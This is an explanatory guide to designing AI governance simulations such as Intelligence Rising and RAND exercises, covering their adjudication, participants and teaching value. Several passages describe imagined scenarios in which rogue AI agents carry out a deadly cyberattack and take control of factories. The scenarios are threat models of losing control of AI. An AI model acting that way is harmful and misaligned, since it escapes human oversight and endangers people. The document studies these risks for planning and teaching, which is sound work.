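# AI governance simulations: how they are designed and who should take part

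## What is an AI governance simulation, and who takes part?

An AI governance simulation is an exercise in which people play governments, AI companies and other bodies, and decide what those bodies do as an imagined AI crisis or race unfolds. Organisers run them to teach, to explore problems that no government has yet faced, to study how people decide, and to rehearse plans. Some sessions last two hours, while others last a week. The players may be undergraduates, policy analysts, company engineers or senior officials. An organiser therefore has to decide early what the exercise is for and who should play.

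### An example, and the terms it needs

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members and discussed how to respond to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In a second turn, they learned that an equally capable competitor to FlowGPT had appeared, with few safeguards. It was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one developer.

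The officials in this example are the players. The arrival of the competing model is an inject, which is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. A facilitator runs the session, and how much they decide varies greatly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes American exercises in which the facilitator played the National Security Advisor and drew out the group's views. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early role-plays in which the facilitator decided what each action led to, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, so the course of play depended heavily on one person's view of how the world works. Deciding the results of actions is called adjudication, and organisers can do it by rules, dice, calculation or judgement. Some give this job to a separate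 group, the "white cell", so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of steering.

Observers watch and take notes without playing. In its exercise handbook, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) tells evaluators not to prompt players and to pass any questions to the facilitator. After play, participants hold a debrief to draw lessons from what happened. CISA's version, the "hot wash", covers whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well and what gaps it revealed. Avin and colleagues also used the debrief to reveal what the facilitator had kept hidden, and let players record any actions they thought the facilitator had resolved wrongly.

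### Wargames, written scenarios and forecasts

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) defines a wargame by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from the players' choices (as set out in Tecott's *Article Review 157*, 2022). A wargame need not involve war. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation, usually a few hours long, in which players respond to a scenario in one or more turns.

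The two overlap to a degree that depends on whether players' decisions have consequences during play. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, distinguishes basic tabletop exercises from more advanced ones. In a basic exercise, the scenario stays fixed while players work through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, scripted messages change the scenario and the players' decisions affect what follows. Smith and colleagues' exercises fall between the two. Players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. The organisers had written this second turn in advance and the players' recommendations could not change it, so the exercises only loosely fit the four-part definition of a wargame.

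Few people keep to the strict definition. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution and helped write the definition, applies it when she designs games. But she collects a much wider range for Hoover's archive, including board games, video games and political discussions around a table.

A written scenario has no players, so its writers decide what every character does. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports on one by a group of European AI researchers, set in 2031. The US vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany and demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. If they refuse, Europe loses American computing power. In a simulation with the same opening, players would answer for the leaders while someone else played the vice president and pushed back, and a second session might end quite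 differently.

A single simulation cannot show how likely an outcome is, because it follows only one of many possible courses of events. In its teaching material on wargames, the Hoover Institution says that they can help to explain why and how an outcome came about, but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. Tecott argues, however, that a game that shows what causes a behaviour should also help researchers to estimate how probable that behaviour is, provided that they design the game as an experiment and repeat it. Her argument has some support in work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, which Avin and colleagues cite. In that work, people who acted out the parties to a conflict came much closer to the real decisions than people, including experts, who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. The researchers could check those games against what the real parties did,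 but nobody can yet do this for a game about a race to AI systems that do not exist.

### Four purposes

An article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, lists three main uses of wargames: teaching, exploration and analysis. For AI governance, it helps to narrow "analysis" to testing a hypothesis and to add a fourth use, rehearsing a procedure, which emergency planners often want.

Teaching games are run for what the players learn. Exploratory games are for problems that are still poorly understood, and the questions players raise can be as useful as their answers. Smith and colleagues found that players could not choose a response to the cyberattack until they had a view on who was behind it. Players wanted to act against China if it was responsible, but wanted its rapid cooperation if the culprit was a rogue AI agent. They could not do both, so one of the main findings was the importance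 of being able to attribute an attack quickly.

To test a hypothesis, researchers have to run a game repeatedly and change one thing. Tecott describes "treatment" and "control" games that differ in a single feature of the scenario or in one inject, so that researchers can attribute a difference in play to that change. Finally, a game can serve as a rehearsal only if there is already a plan to rehearse. FEMA lists validating plans and procedures among the uses of a tabletop exercise, but players in Smith and colleagues' sessions thought that the United States had no adequate plan for the simulated crisis.

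These purposes conflict. In Tecott's example, a teacher who wants students to leave with a healthier fear that conventional fighting could turn nuclear may adjudicate so that escalation happens. A scholar who wants to know whether cyberattacks make nuclear use more likely cannot do the same without spoiling the result. People who later treat the record of a teaching game as evidence of how leaders behave usually don't realize they have the same problem.

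### Bartels's four types of policy game

In 2020, RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels published a typology of games that inform policy, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues summarise in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). All four of her types involve collecting data from play, and the typology does not cover teaching games.

- *System exploration* games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may change over time. Smith and colleagues' exercises fit here, since they set out to learn which issues, capabilities and plans would matter in an AI crisis.
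- *Alternative conditions* games compare what players decide in different circumstances. Schneider's team at Hoover has run one on a crisis between the United States and China with about 300 participants. Players receive a new AI-enabled weapon and choose how to use it; then something goes wrong with the weapon, and the researchers look at how its use changes.
- *Innovation* games are a search for options outside current policy. No AI example is a pure case, but Avin and colleagues used a device that suits the purpose. They told players to be realistic without being too conservative: roughly one action in ten should be something to which the player gave only a 10% chance of happening.
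- *Evaluation* games let organisers judge players' actions against a standard. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) contains a proposal for exercises on, for instance, an attempt by an insider to steal an AI laboratory's internal agent. Organisers would measure how fast players triaged the incident, whether they adopted mitigations, how long the compromise lasted and how well they disclosed it. This is still a plan, with no results from play.

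The type of game affects who should play. An organisation learns little about its own readiness from an evaluation game unless the people who would handle a real incident take part. An alternative conditions game needs enough players for a comparison, so it is hard to run with cabinet ministers.

### Three groups of participants

Military wargames have long chosen players to suit the question being studied. *Building a Pipeline of Wargaming Talent* (Bartels, 2018) describes games in which junior service members explore tactics, games in which officers and experts work on whole theatres of war, and games in which senior decision-makers discuss emerging strategic crises. Players in AI governance simulations can also usefully be divided into three groups, which differ in authority, knowledge and available time.

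| Group | Authority | Knowledge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and trainees: people who are studying or preparing to work in AI or AI policy | No decision-making post in the field | Often good on AI itself, thin on how institutions decide | Can often give a class session or longer, and can repeat it |
| Practitioners: policy staff, analysts, engineers, incident responders | Advise and carry out, but do not take the final decision | Detailed in their own area | Hours, sometimes days, if the employer agrees |
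| Senior decision-makers: serving ministers, legislators, top officials, AI company executives | Can commit their institutions | Know what their institution can and will do; technical knowledge varies | Usually very little |

The entries are tendencies, and knowledge is the least predictable of the three. A doctoral student in machine learning may understand the AI model in a scenario better than anyone in a real cabinet would. Time is more predictable, and designers plan around it. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues report, RAND set a two-hour limit and required no preparation so that the team could run them many times with different audiences.

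Job titles can hide these differences. Suppose the question is whether to shut down a model that the state itself has funded, as in the FlowGPT scenario. A serving minister knows the present budget, the coalition and the legal advice, and could act the next morning on what she learned. She also has the most to lose by thinking aloud, because her remarks can leak and be mistaken for policy, even though RAND lists having results that do not directly affect the real world as a basic characteristic of a game. A former minister has taken decisions of this weight and can talk about them more freely, but he can no longer commit anyone to anything, and his experience is of a different government facing different technology. The minister's adviser may know the issue better than either of them and would write the options paper. But an adviser playing the minister has to guess how the minister would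 weigh the issue against other priorities.

So the three are different players, even when they are assigned the same role. Reports do not always distinguish between them. For example, Smith and colleagues count "current or former" principals, meaning the most senior officials, in a single row of their participant table, so a reader cannot tell how many were still in office when they played.

### From cold-war crises to AI crises

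Prussian officers developed wargames in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy. In the 1950s, researchers at RAND created a political version in which specialists played governments in imagined cold-war crises. Between 1962 and 1967 the US government ran the Sigma games on Vietnam, which covered diplomacy, intelligence and economics as much as fighting. Senior officials had little time, so the organisers of the 1964 games split the players into two groups, according to Schneider. A working group of colonels, brigadier generals and senior civilians met every day for two weeks and made recommendations to a cabinet of principals, who met less often. The cabinet included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the director of the CIA, John McCone. A control team of regional and military experts decided the consequences of the players' choices.

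AI role-plays began in universities rather than in government. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried a first exercise on AI strategy. In the unstructured games that followed, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had tested the game at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. By then it had become Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise with fixed teams and rules. Its three lead facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

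Research organisations close to government then began running these simulations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation that its staff ran in Washington in April 2025, alongside a symposium on emerging technologies. RAND began its four runs of the cyberattack scenario that spring. A year later, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reported on ten more RAND exercises, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was a partner in the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

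### The people who are easiest to recruit

Students are easy to recruit because they have a set timetable and a teacher who can book the room. Think tank analysts often work in the same office as the organiser. Ministers are harder to recruit because other people control their schedules, and a crisis may force them to cancel on the day. The easiest players to find therefore tend to have the least authority, and the records of who played fit this pattern.

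Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 38 were for existing groups. By Gruetzemacher and colleagues' count, half of those 38 were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, and four were for AI companies. Their count has no category for government bodies. The organisers found groups largely by word of mouth, which kept the games within circles already interested in AI risk.

RAND invited officials from the State, Treasury, Commerce and defence departments and the intelligence agencies, but 33 of the 50 players in Smith and colleagues' table were analysts, and 7 were current or former principals. The mix also changed sharply between runs. In the third exercise, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none was a principal. The fourth had three principals, eight government staff and no analysts. Both groups played the president's most senior security advisers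 in the same crisis, and Smith and colleagues compiled their findings across all four runs.

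## How does a simulation turn players' decisions into events?

Someone has to settle what each of the players' decisions leads to before play can continue. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator does this during the game, using rules and dice. In RAND's crisis exercises, the organisers write the next event before the players arrive. Both methods can produce a convincing story, but what a reader can learn from it depends on who decided what happened next.

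### A turn in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has four teams. Two play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the early tabletop version, Avin and colleagues gave each government team two characters, a president and a defence chief, and each company team a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Players received one sheet about their character and another about their organisation.

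A round covers two years of game time. Teams first bargain with each other, then each commits to two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, such as a new law, a cyberattack or a hiring campaign. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that this limit creates an "attention economy". For example, a government that uses both actions on a dispute over Taiwan has none left for regulating AI in that round.

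Each team divides its AI research effort, measured in "talent", among projects. In the later game, talent stands for data and computing power as well as researchers. Players choose projects from a technology tree, a chart showing which technologies must come before others. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, teams must assign all their talent every round, either to safety work or to new products.

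Successful research makes a team stronger. One card on the slides, "General Language Model", gives a team an extra unit of talent. Other cards at the same level are a product worth one point of budget and a capability, automated propaganda, worth one point of soft power. Besides talent, teams keep track of four resources:

- hard power, for military action
- soft power, for shaping opinion, attracting talent and passing laws
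- cyber power, for hacking and for defending against it
- budget, for hiring people and strengthening the other powers.

Policy actions draw on these resources and can also change them.

In each round, all the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves the choices together. For example, a company may use a round to recruit for a laboratory that its government is about to seize. Teams can also keep a policy action or research project secret, and the facilitator then works out the result privately. Under the rules on the slides, at least one of a team's two actions must be public.

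Avin and colleagues used dice to add chance. They gave a research project one die for each unit of talent, and on the player slides a five or a six counts as a success. If one success is enough, a project with *n* dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. That is 33% for one die, 70% for three and 91% for six, so a large laboratory will probably make its breakthrough but could still fail. The facilitator also rolls dice for policy actions. But because players can try anything, the facilitator first has to decide what an action would involve and who could stop it, which takes much of the judgement in the game.

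Some events come from outside the teams. Every two rounds, the facilitator rolls for an American presidential election, taking account of conditions in the game such as unemployment or foreign interference. The facilitator can also announce that an outside company has made a breakthrough.

### What the online version changed

When the game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, using Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, the designers also changed the rules, reducing the technology tree to two lanes. One lane covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in increasingly complex environments. Avin and colleagues had noticed in the earlier game that players with many research options often chose at random or quickly took one that seemed good enough.

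The designers also added "concerns", which are predefined harms from particular uses of AI. Players can reduce them only by using actions they might want for something else. Unaddressed concerns lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

The online version has formal ways to win and lose. A team wins if it safely develops a "transformative" AI technology. In the game this means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the designers treat as an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems that together can do a similar range of work. A team also wins if it holds one of its four resources three points above the next highest team's for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops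 a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

These conditions affect how people play. The slides list ways for everyone to lose but no way for everyone to win, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. They also report that states often build up military or cyber power because this is a route to victory. When players race, it is therefore hard to tell how much is due to the situation and how much to the scoring.

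The rules for the ending have a similar effect. If several teams deploy a transformative system, each team rolls separately for safety, and one failure spoils the outcome. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure). The chance of a good ending is then 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. More deployments make a good ending less likely, even if every team is as careful as a lone developer. This may well be true in the real world too, but the designers built the assumption into the rules, so playing the game cannot confirm it.

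CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, an introduction to the game from the Cambridge centre where Avin developed it, explains that adding fixed roles, resources and dice mechanisms made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed. Facilitators still had to rule on free-form actions, and when the game was played online, they found it harder to keep track of the state of the game's world than they did in person, because many video chats and private messages were going on at once.

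### One turn, with invented numbers

The scores, dice rolls and events in this example are invented, and so are three simplifying rules: each point of power a team commits to an action gives it one die, one success is enough, and the defender wins ties. The order of play and the victory condition come from the real game.

| Team | Soft power | Hard power | Cyber power | Budget | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
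| United States | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Alphabet | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tencent | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The US team publicly orders the nationalisation of Alphabet's AI division. China publicly proposes a treaty on AI safety and secretly commits three points of cyber power to copying Alphabet's research. Alphabet, which does not know about either plan, puts all five units of its talent into the next language technology, while Tencent works on safety.

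The facilitator now resolves the round. Alphabet rolls 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so its research succeeds and it gains a sixth unit of talent. China rolls 1, 3 and 4, and its hack fails. The facilitator tells the Chinese team privately. The facilitator must also decide whether Alphabet noticed the attempt, and in this example decides that it did not.

A facilitator who believes that an American president could take over a company in an emergency might let the nationalisation order stand. Alphabet's six units of talent and four points of cyber power would then pass to the US team, which would have eight of each. China has five points of cyber power, so it would be three behind, and the United States would win unless somebody closed that gap during the next round. The Chinese team would have about half an hour and two actions to prevent this, and an attack would be an obvious choice.

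Another facilitator might expect Alphabet to go to court, and call for a contest of soft power between the government and the company. The US team would roll five dice against Alphabet's three, which gives it about a 55% chance of getting more successes. If the US team gets one success and Alphabet gets two, the court blocks the order and Alphabet keeps its laboratory.

| At the start of the next round | The order stands | The court blocks the order |
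|---|---|---|
| US talent | 8 | 2 |
| Alphabet's talent | 0 | 6 |
| US cyber power compared with China's | 3 points ahead | 1 point behind |
| Chance that the owner of Alphabet's laboratory gets the next technology | 96% | 91% |
| Likely subject of the next round | How China can stop a US victory | Whether Alphabet will still cooperate with its government |

The players made the same choices in both versions, and the dice rolls for research and hacking were the same. The next round could be about a possible war or a quarrel between a company and its government, depending mainly on what the facilitator believes about American law. One group could leave convinced that nationalisation leads to conflict, and the other that governments cannot control large AI companies.

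Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the three facilitators varied in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. They describe these variations as small, but in the example a single ruling is enough to change the direction of the game.

### When a ruling comes back as a finding

The facilitators' views can also appear among the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often gives China an advantage. They also explain that when the US team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators made the team pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. The facilitators may be right about American politics, but the games cannot be evidence for their view because the extra checks were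 based on it.

The same is true of one of their main messages to policymakers, that governments constantly struggle to catch up with AI companies. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause concerns unless governments acted early. They also made technology advance faster than their own median estimates, so that players would feel how quickly things might change. By 2025 they thought this speed had proved surprisingly accurate. Because the designers set the speed, its accuracy reflects their good judgement about AI progress in 2019 and 2020 rather than the players' decisions.

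What players try to do is better evidence than what happens to them afterwards. For example, the Chinese government and Chinese company teams often spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together, although nobody had told them to. More worryingly, no team in any game chose to delay deploying a transformative system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This result came from the players' decisions rather than the facilitator's rulings. But deploying the system is one of the ways to win, and the players did not have to live with the consequences, so it is only weak evidence of what a real chief executive would do.

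Some findings reflect both the players' decisions and how the game resolves them. The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more concerned about military conflict over AI, partly because the team in second place attacked the leader in quite a few games. The players chose to attack, but the damage and whether a wider war followed depended on the dice and the facilitator. The games therefore give some evidence that a country falling behind would be tempted to attack, but much less evidence about what would happen next.

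Even a neutral procedure can influence players. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may run a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more work the players put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat. Usually at least one team defects. However, the check forces players to consider cheating even if they had never thought of it, and nobody in a real government is asked that question.

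The games show that a runaway AI race is easy to imagine and that well-informed people readily play their part in it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes too far when it says the project validates growing alarm about runaway competition and the reckless use of unsafe technology, because the game's designers already had this worry and wrote it into the rules.

The way the facilitators collected their findings makes it harder to separate the players' behaviour from the facilitators' own views. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher helped to design the game, facilitated all 43 sessions between them and then wrote the main study of those sessions with Alexander Saeri, who did not facilitate. The three facilitators also shared lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent, as they acknowledge.

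Record forms exist for 17 of the 43 games. In each, the facilitator recounted the main events from early in the game to the end and ranked how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage and military threats. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client, so at least about fifteen games have neither a form nor a report. To help with recall, Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of the forms he had filled in. Each facilitator then wrote down his answers to the research questions alone, and afterward the three sorted the answers together. This is a sensible way to gather the impressions of three experienced people, but for many games there is nothing to check those impressions against.

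### RAND's "Day After" method

RAND's exercises avoid rulings during play almost entirely. Their format goes back to a project for the US Air Force after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how teams received scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a nonaligned country, then had to work out a policy response. RAND later used the method for other subjects. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior national security figures and representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries faced an imagined crisis that combined cyberattacks with a regional conflict.

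The AI version has ten to sixteen players. In the runs that Smith and colleagues report, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. RAND sets its scenarios only 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that the world is much as it is today, apart from the changes in the scenario.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who can ask questions. They then discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on what to recommend to the president. RAND asks for only light role-play. A player acting as Secretary of the Treasury should represent that department's interests, but need not imitate any real secretary. The organisers then present the second turn, in which the crisis usually gets worse. At the end, the facilitator asks players to revisit their first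 recommendations. Some groups also "backcast", or consider what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

Suppose one group responds to the cyberattack by recommending an immediate shutdown of vulnerable systems, while another prepares to confront China. Both groups then get the same prewritten second turn, in which they learn that the AI agents behind the attack have begun taking control of factories. The players may feel that the shutdown failed or that the confrontation wasted a vital week, but nobody has worked out whether a shutdown would have slowed the agents or a confrontation would have led to war. A scripted inject can therefore show how players react to an event, but not that their earlier choices caused it.

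RAND's exercise could serve its purpose without showing whether a response would have worked. Smith and colleagues only wanted to know which issues, capabilities and plans would matter. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts then searched the notes for these points.

The script also has an advantage over free adjudication, because every group faces the same problem. If several groups ask for the same information at the same point, the organisers can be fairly sure that no facilitator's ruling prompted the request. Comparisons between groups are not exact, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Girven, in a post for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, says that the centre eventually intends to combine findings from different scenarios as well.

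A scripted simulation still reflects its organisers' beliefs. The RAND team deliberately weighted the cyberattack scenario towards the risk of losing control of AI because the harm could be very large, though they admitted that it is unclear how such a loss of control might happen. Players who have to deal with runaway AI agents will naturally ask for a plan to stop them. We can learn from their requests what such a plan would have to cover, but not how likely it is to be needed.

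Similarly, players can suggest their own courses of action, but the organisers have chosen the options at the centre of the discussion. Readers can see much of this because RAND publishes a summary of each turn and the decisions that players had to make. A ruling that a facilitator made in the last ten minutes of a four-hour game is much harder to reconstruct.

### Tsunami: relations between states

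In a "Day After" exercise, the players act as advisers to one government. Other countries appear only in the briefings and cannot respond to what the players recommend, so the format is unsuitable for studying how two governments might drive each other into a race.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about how developing and deploying AGI could affect relations between states. In the game, national leaders have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while also dealing with economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND draws lessons from it about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

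Any game on this subject has to link progress in AI to national power, and the designers' assumptions about that link affect how sensible players behave. If the designers assume that a lead of a few months gives a country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have good reason to act early, perhaps by force, whereas they can wait and catch up if the benefits arrive slowly as firms and armies learn to use the technology. A finding that AGI makes states more aggressive is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about how quickly AGI increases national power. Experts disagree about that assumption, so a careful designer would run the game with more than one version of it.

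### Making rulings easier to check

Someone has to adjudicate if players' choices are to have consequences, but organisers can make the rulings less dependent on one person. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention two established options, which are to give the rulings to a white cell, the separate group described earlier, or to run a matrix game, where the adjudicator uses a table to weigh an action against the resources behind it. The table gives players something more specific to dispute than a general impression, though someone still has to decide what goes into it.

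A newer option is to have a language model decide the results of players' moves. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes software that can respond to any move a player makes and create unexpected injects based on what has happened in the game. Organisers could put the same move to such a system a hundred times to see how much its rulings vary, which would be impractical with a human facilitator. But even consistent rulings may be wrong, because they depend on the model's assumptions about how governments and companies behave, which are harder to question than a colleague's.

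Any organiser could take the simpler step of writing down each important ruling, with the reason for it and the odds, so that players could challenge it in the debrief. The organisers could also replay the next round under a different ruling. In the invented example, they could let the nationalisation stand but leave Alphabet's cyber power out of the transfer, so that the United States would no longer be about to win. If Chinese teams attacked when the cyber power moved and usually held back when it did not, the likely cause of the crisis would be the victory rule rather than nationalisation itself.

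## What do students and trainees gain from taking part?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising primarily for teaching, and they want it to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players face decisions that ministers and company leaders may have to make in the coming years.

Enjoying a simulation, learning facts from it and understanding other players' decisions are separate gains that are easy to confuse. A student may enjoy an afternoon's play and remember nothing from it, or remember a lot about computer chips without understanding why the other team acted as it did. There is the least evidence on whether taking part later affects anyone's career.

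### Who played Intelligence Rising

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences. The other 38 were for existing groups, and the table breaks these down using the list in the journal version of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study.

| Type of group | Games | Of which paid |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 |
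| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 21 |

The study's text gives 22 paid games and 17 free ones, a total of 39. There is an extra game probably because one of the paid games took place at a conference.

Half of the 38 games were for students and trainees, including 14 of the 21 that a client paid for. All seven university courses paid, while two of the four sessions for AI companies were free. Student courses and societies therefore provide most of the project's paying customers as well as a convenient audience.

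Gruetzemacher and colleagues also estimated what the players did for a living, since the type of group doesn't show exactly who took part. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to enter those fields. A further 14 games had at least a couple of players from either category. Most sessions for existing groups had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three.

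### Enjoyment is not evidence of learning

Nobody has yet published a controlled study of what students learn from an AI governance simulation. The best evidence comes from courses in politics and international relations, where teachers have used simulations for decades.

Students usually enjoy courses built around simulations. *The Senate Sandbox* (Craig, Dennehy and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 courses in which hundreds of American students spent a month or longer playing US senators. The students rated these courses more highly than other courses in the same departments. At one university, the legislative politics course scored 0.30 to 0.40 points below the department's average on a five-point scale when it was taught through lectures. After the teachers switched to a simulation, it scored 0.30 to 0.45 points above the average.

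Craig and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as evidence of learning. Students are poor judges of which teaching methods work, and they may rate a simulation highly just because it was fun. They can judge whether a class held their attention, though, and people rarely learn much without paying attention.

### What students remember

The most encouraging result on factual learning comes from an introductory international relations course with 244 students. Over three years, the teachers used simulations in some sections and held debates and discussions in others. *Disentangling Perception and Performance* reports that students in the simulation sections did better in both the weekly quizzes and the final exam, whether they were high or low performers. This is a harder test than a comparison with lectures, because students in a debate also take an active part. But it was a natural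 experiment rather than a randomised one, so the sections may have differed in other ways.

Whether students seem to learn more from a simulation or a lecture can depend on when they are tested. Wunische compared a lecture with a 30-minute simulation. Students learned more from the lecture at first, but those who took part in the simulation remembered more of the material over the long term.

Another political scientist waited three months before testing undergraduates who had played Israeli decision-makers responding to an approaching Iranian civilian plane as a clock counted down. She gave them an anonymous quiz for extra credit, with ten questions on each of four topics. She had taught one topic with the simulation and a debrief, one with the simulation alone, one with class discussion and a research essay, and one with discussion alone. Students did best on the topic taught with the simulation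 and debrief, almost as well on the one taught with the simulation alone, and worse on the two taught without a simulation.

This is some of the best evidence that students still remember a simulation months later, but the comparison has a weakness. The questions on the simulated topics were about crises and how governments make decisions in them, while the other questions were about actors and power in world politics. Students may find a crisis easier to remember than a theory of power, however each is taught.

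Other research is less favourable. Clark and Scherpereel (2023), in *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, studied an annual three-day simulation of European Union politics in Washington, which about 150 undergraduates attend. Over four years, teachers at six universities and colleges surveyed students before and after the event. They also surveyed students taking lecture courses on the EU at the same institutions. The simulation increased students' knowledge and engagement, but not always by more than the lecture courses did. It may also have improved students' public speaking and leadership.

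Students were not randomly assigned to the simulation, so those who joined may have been keener from the start. They also received their roles early in the autumn and spent weeks studying the politicians they would play. Some of what they gained may have come from this research, which a teacher could set as homework without any simulation.

*Simulating Diplomacy* reports that tests before and after play showed that students in a course on American foreign policy learned from simulations published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Such tests cannot show whether the students learned more than they would have in another kind of class. The article also notes that quantitative studies have been more divided about simulations than qualitative studies, which tend to favour them. In *Going Beyond the Existing Consensus*, Lee and Shirkey point out that few studies of games in international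 relations teaching have directly measured how effective the games are, and that it is unclear whether games help all students equally.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a good simulation teaches facts about as well as other methods or better, and students may remember them for longer. Expecting a bigger advantage would be unwise.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The EU has a real legislative procedure, so a teacher can check whether students understand it. A game about a race to AGI mixes facts with the designers' guesses, and nobody can mark a student right or wrong about the order in which future technologies will arrive. A student who remembers every step of a fictional technology tree has learned the game and may have picked up false beliefs from it. A fair test would have to stick to things that are already known, such as where companies get their chips or what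 powers a government has over those companies.

### Understanding the other side

Teachers also hope that students who play someone else will come to see the world from that person's perspective. Clark and Scherpereel tested this by checking whether students moved towards the views of the politician they played. For example, a student who dislikes payments from rich EU countries to poor ones might become more sympathetic after playing the prime minister of a poor one. The simulation influenced attitudes, particularly among students who started without strong beliefs.

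Moving towards someone's view is an imperfect measure of understanding. A good negotiator can explain what the other side wants and why without agreeing with any of it. Students can also agree with a character they have misunderstood. This is a particular risk in AI simulations, because players usually have much less time to prepare. Before the EU event, students read their politician's speeches and watch interviews, whereas players in the early version of Intelligence Rising had two information sheets.

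Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many of their players, who came mainly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. The facilitators add that confident players did not necessarily portray their roles accurately. So when European students play the Chinese leadership, their classmates may mostly learn what Europeans think about China.

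An early online game with people from an AI safety training camp shows both the value of role-play and this problem. The player in charge of China had played before and expected the others to be kind and cooperative. He planned to take advantage of this to teach them to be careful with ruthless partners. He negotiated a safety agreement with the US team while secretly building up China's cyber power. He then redrafted the agreement without the promise not to hack, and the American player signed it in a hurry without noticing.

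When China came close to winning, the US team agreed to overlook some research by Alphabet that broke the agreement. Alphabet then went further than the US team had intended, China attacked it, and the game ended with an American nuclear strike and a Chinese victory. One of the American players wrote afterwards that he had about two minutes to stop Alphabet and spent them pulling his hair out. The game gave him his first gut feeling for how a mistake like this could happen.

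That gain would be hard to get from a lecture. But the same player admitted that he had kept switching between playing a plausible American administration and playing an altruist in the White House. One man chose China's strategy, partly to teach the other players a lesson. He thought it was broadly in line with how Chinese officials behave, though probably too calculating. The players learned how it feels when a partner betrays them, but they had little reason to treat the game as evidence of how likely the Chinese government is to do so.

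### Changes in what players believe about AI

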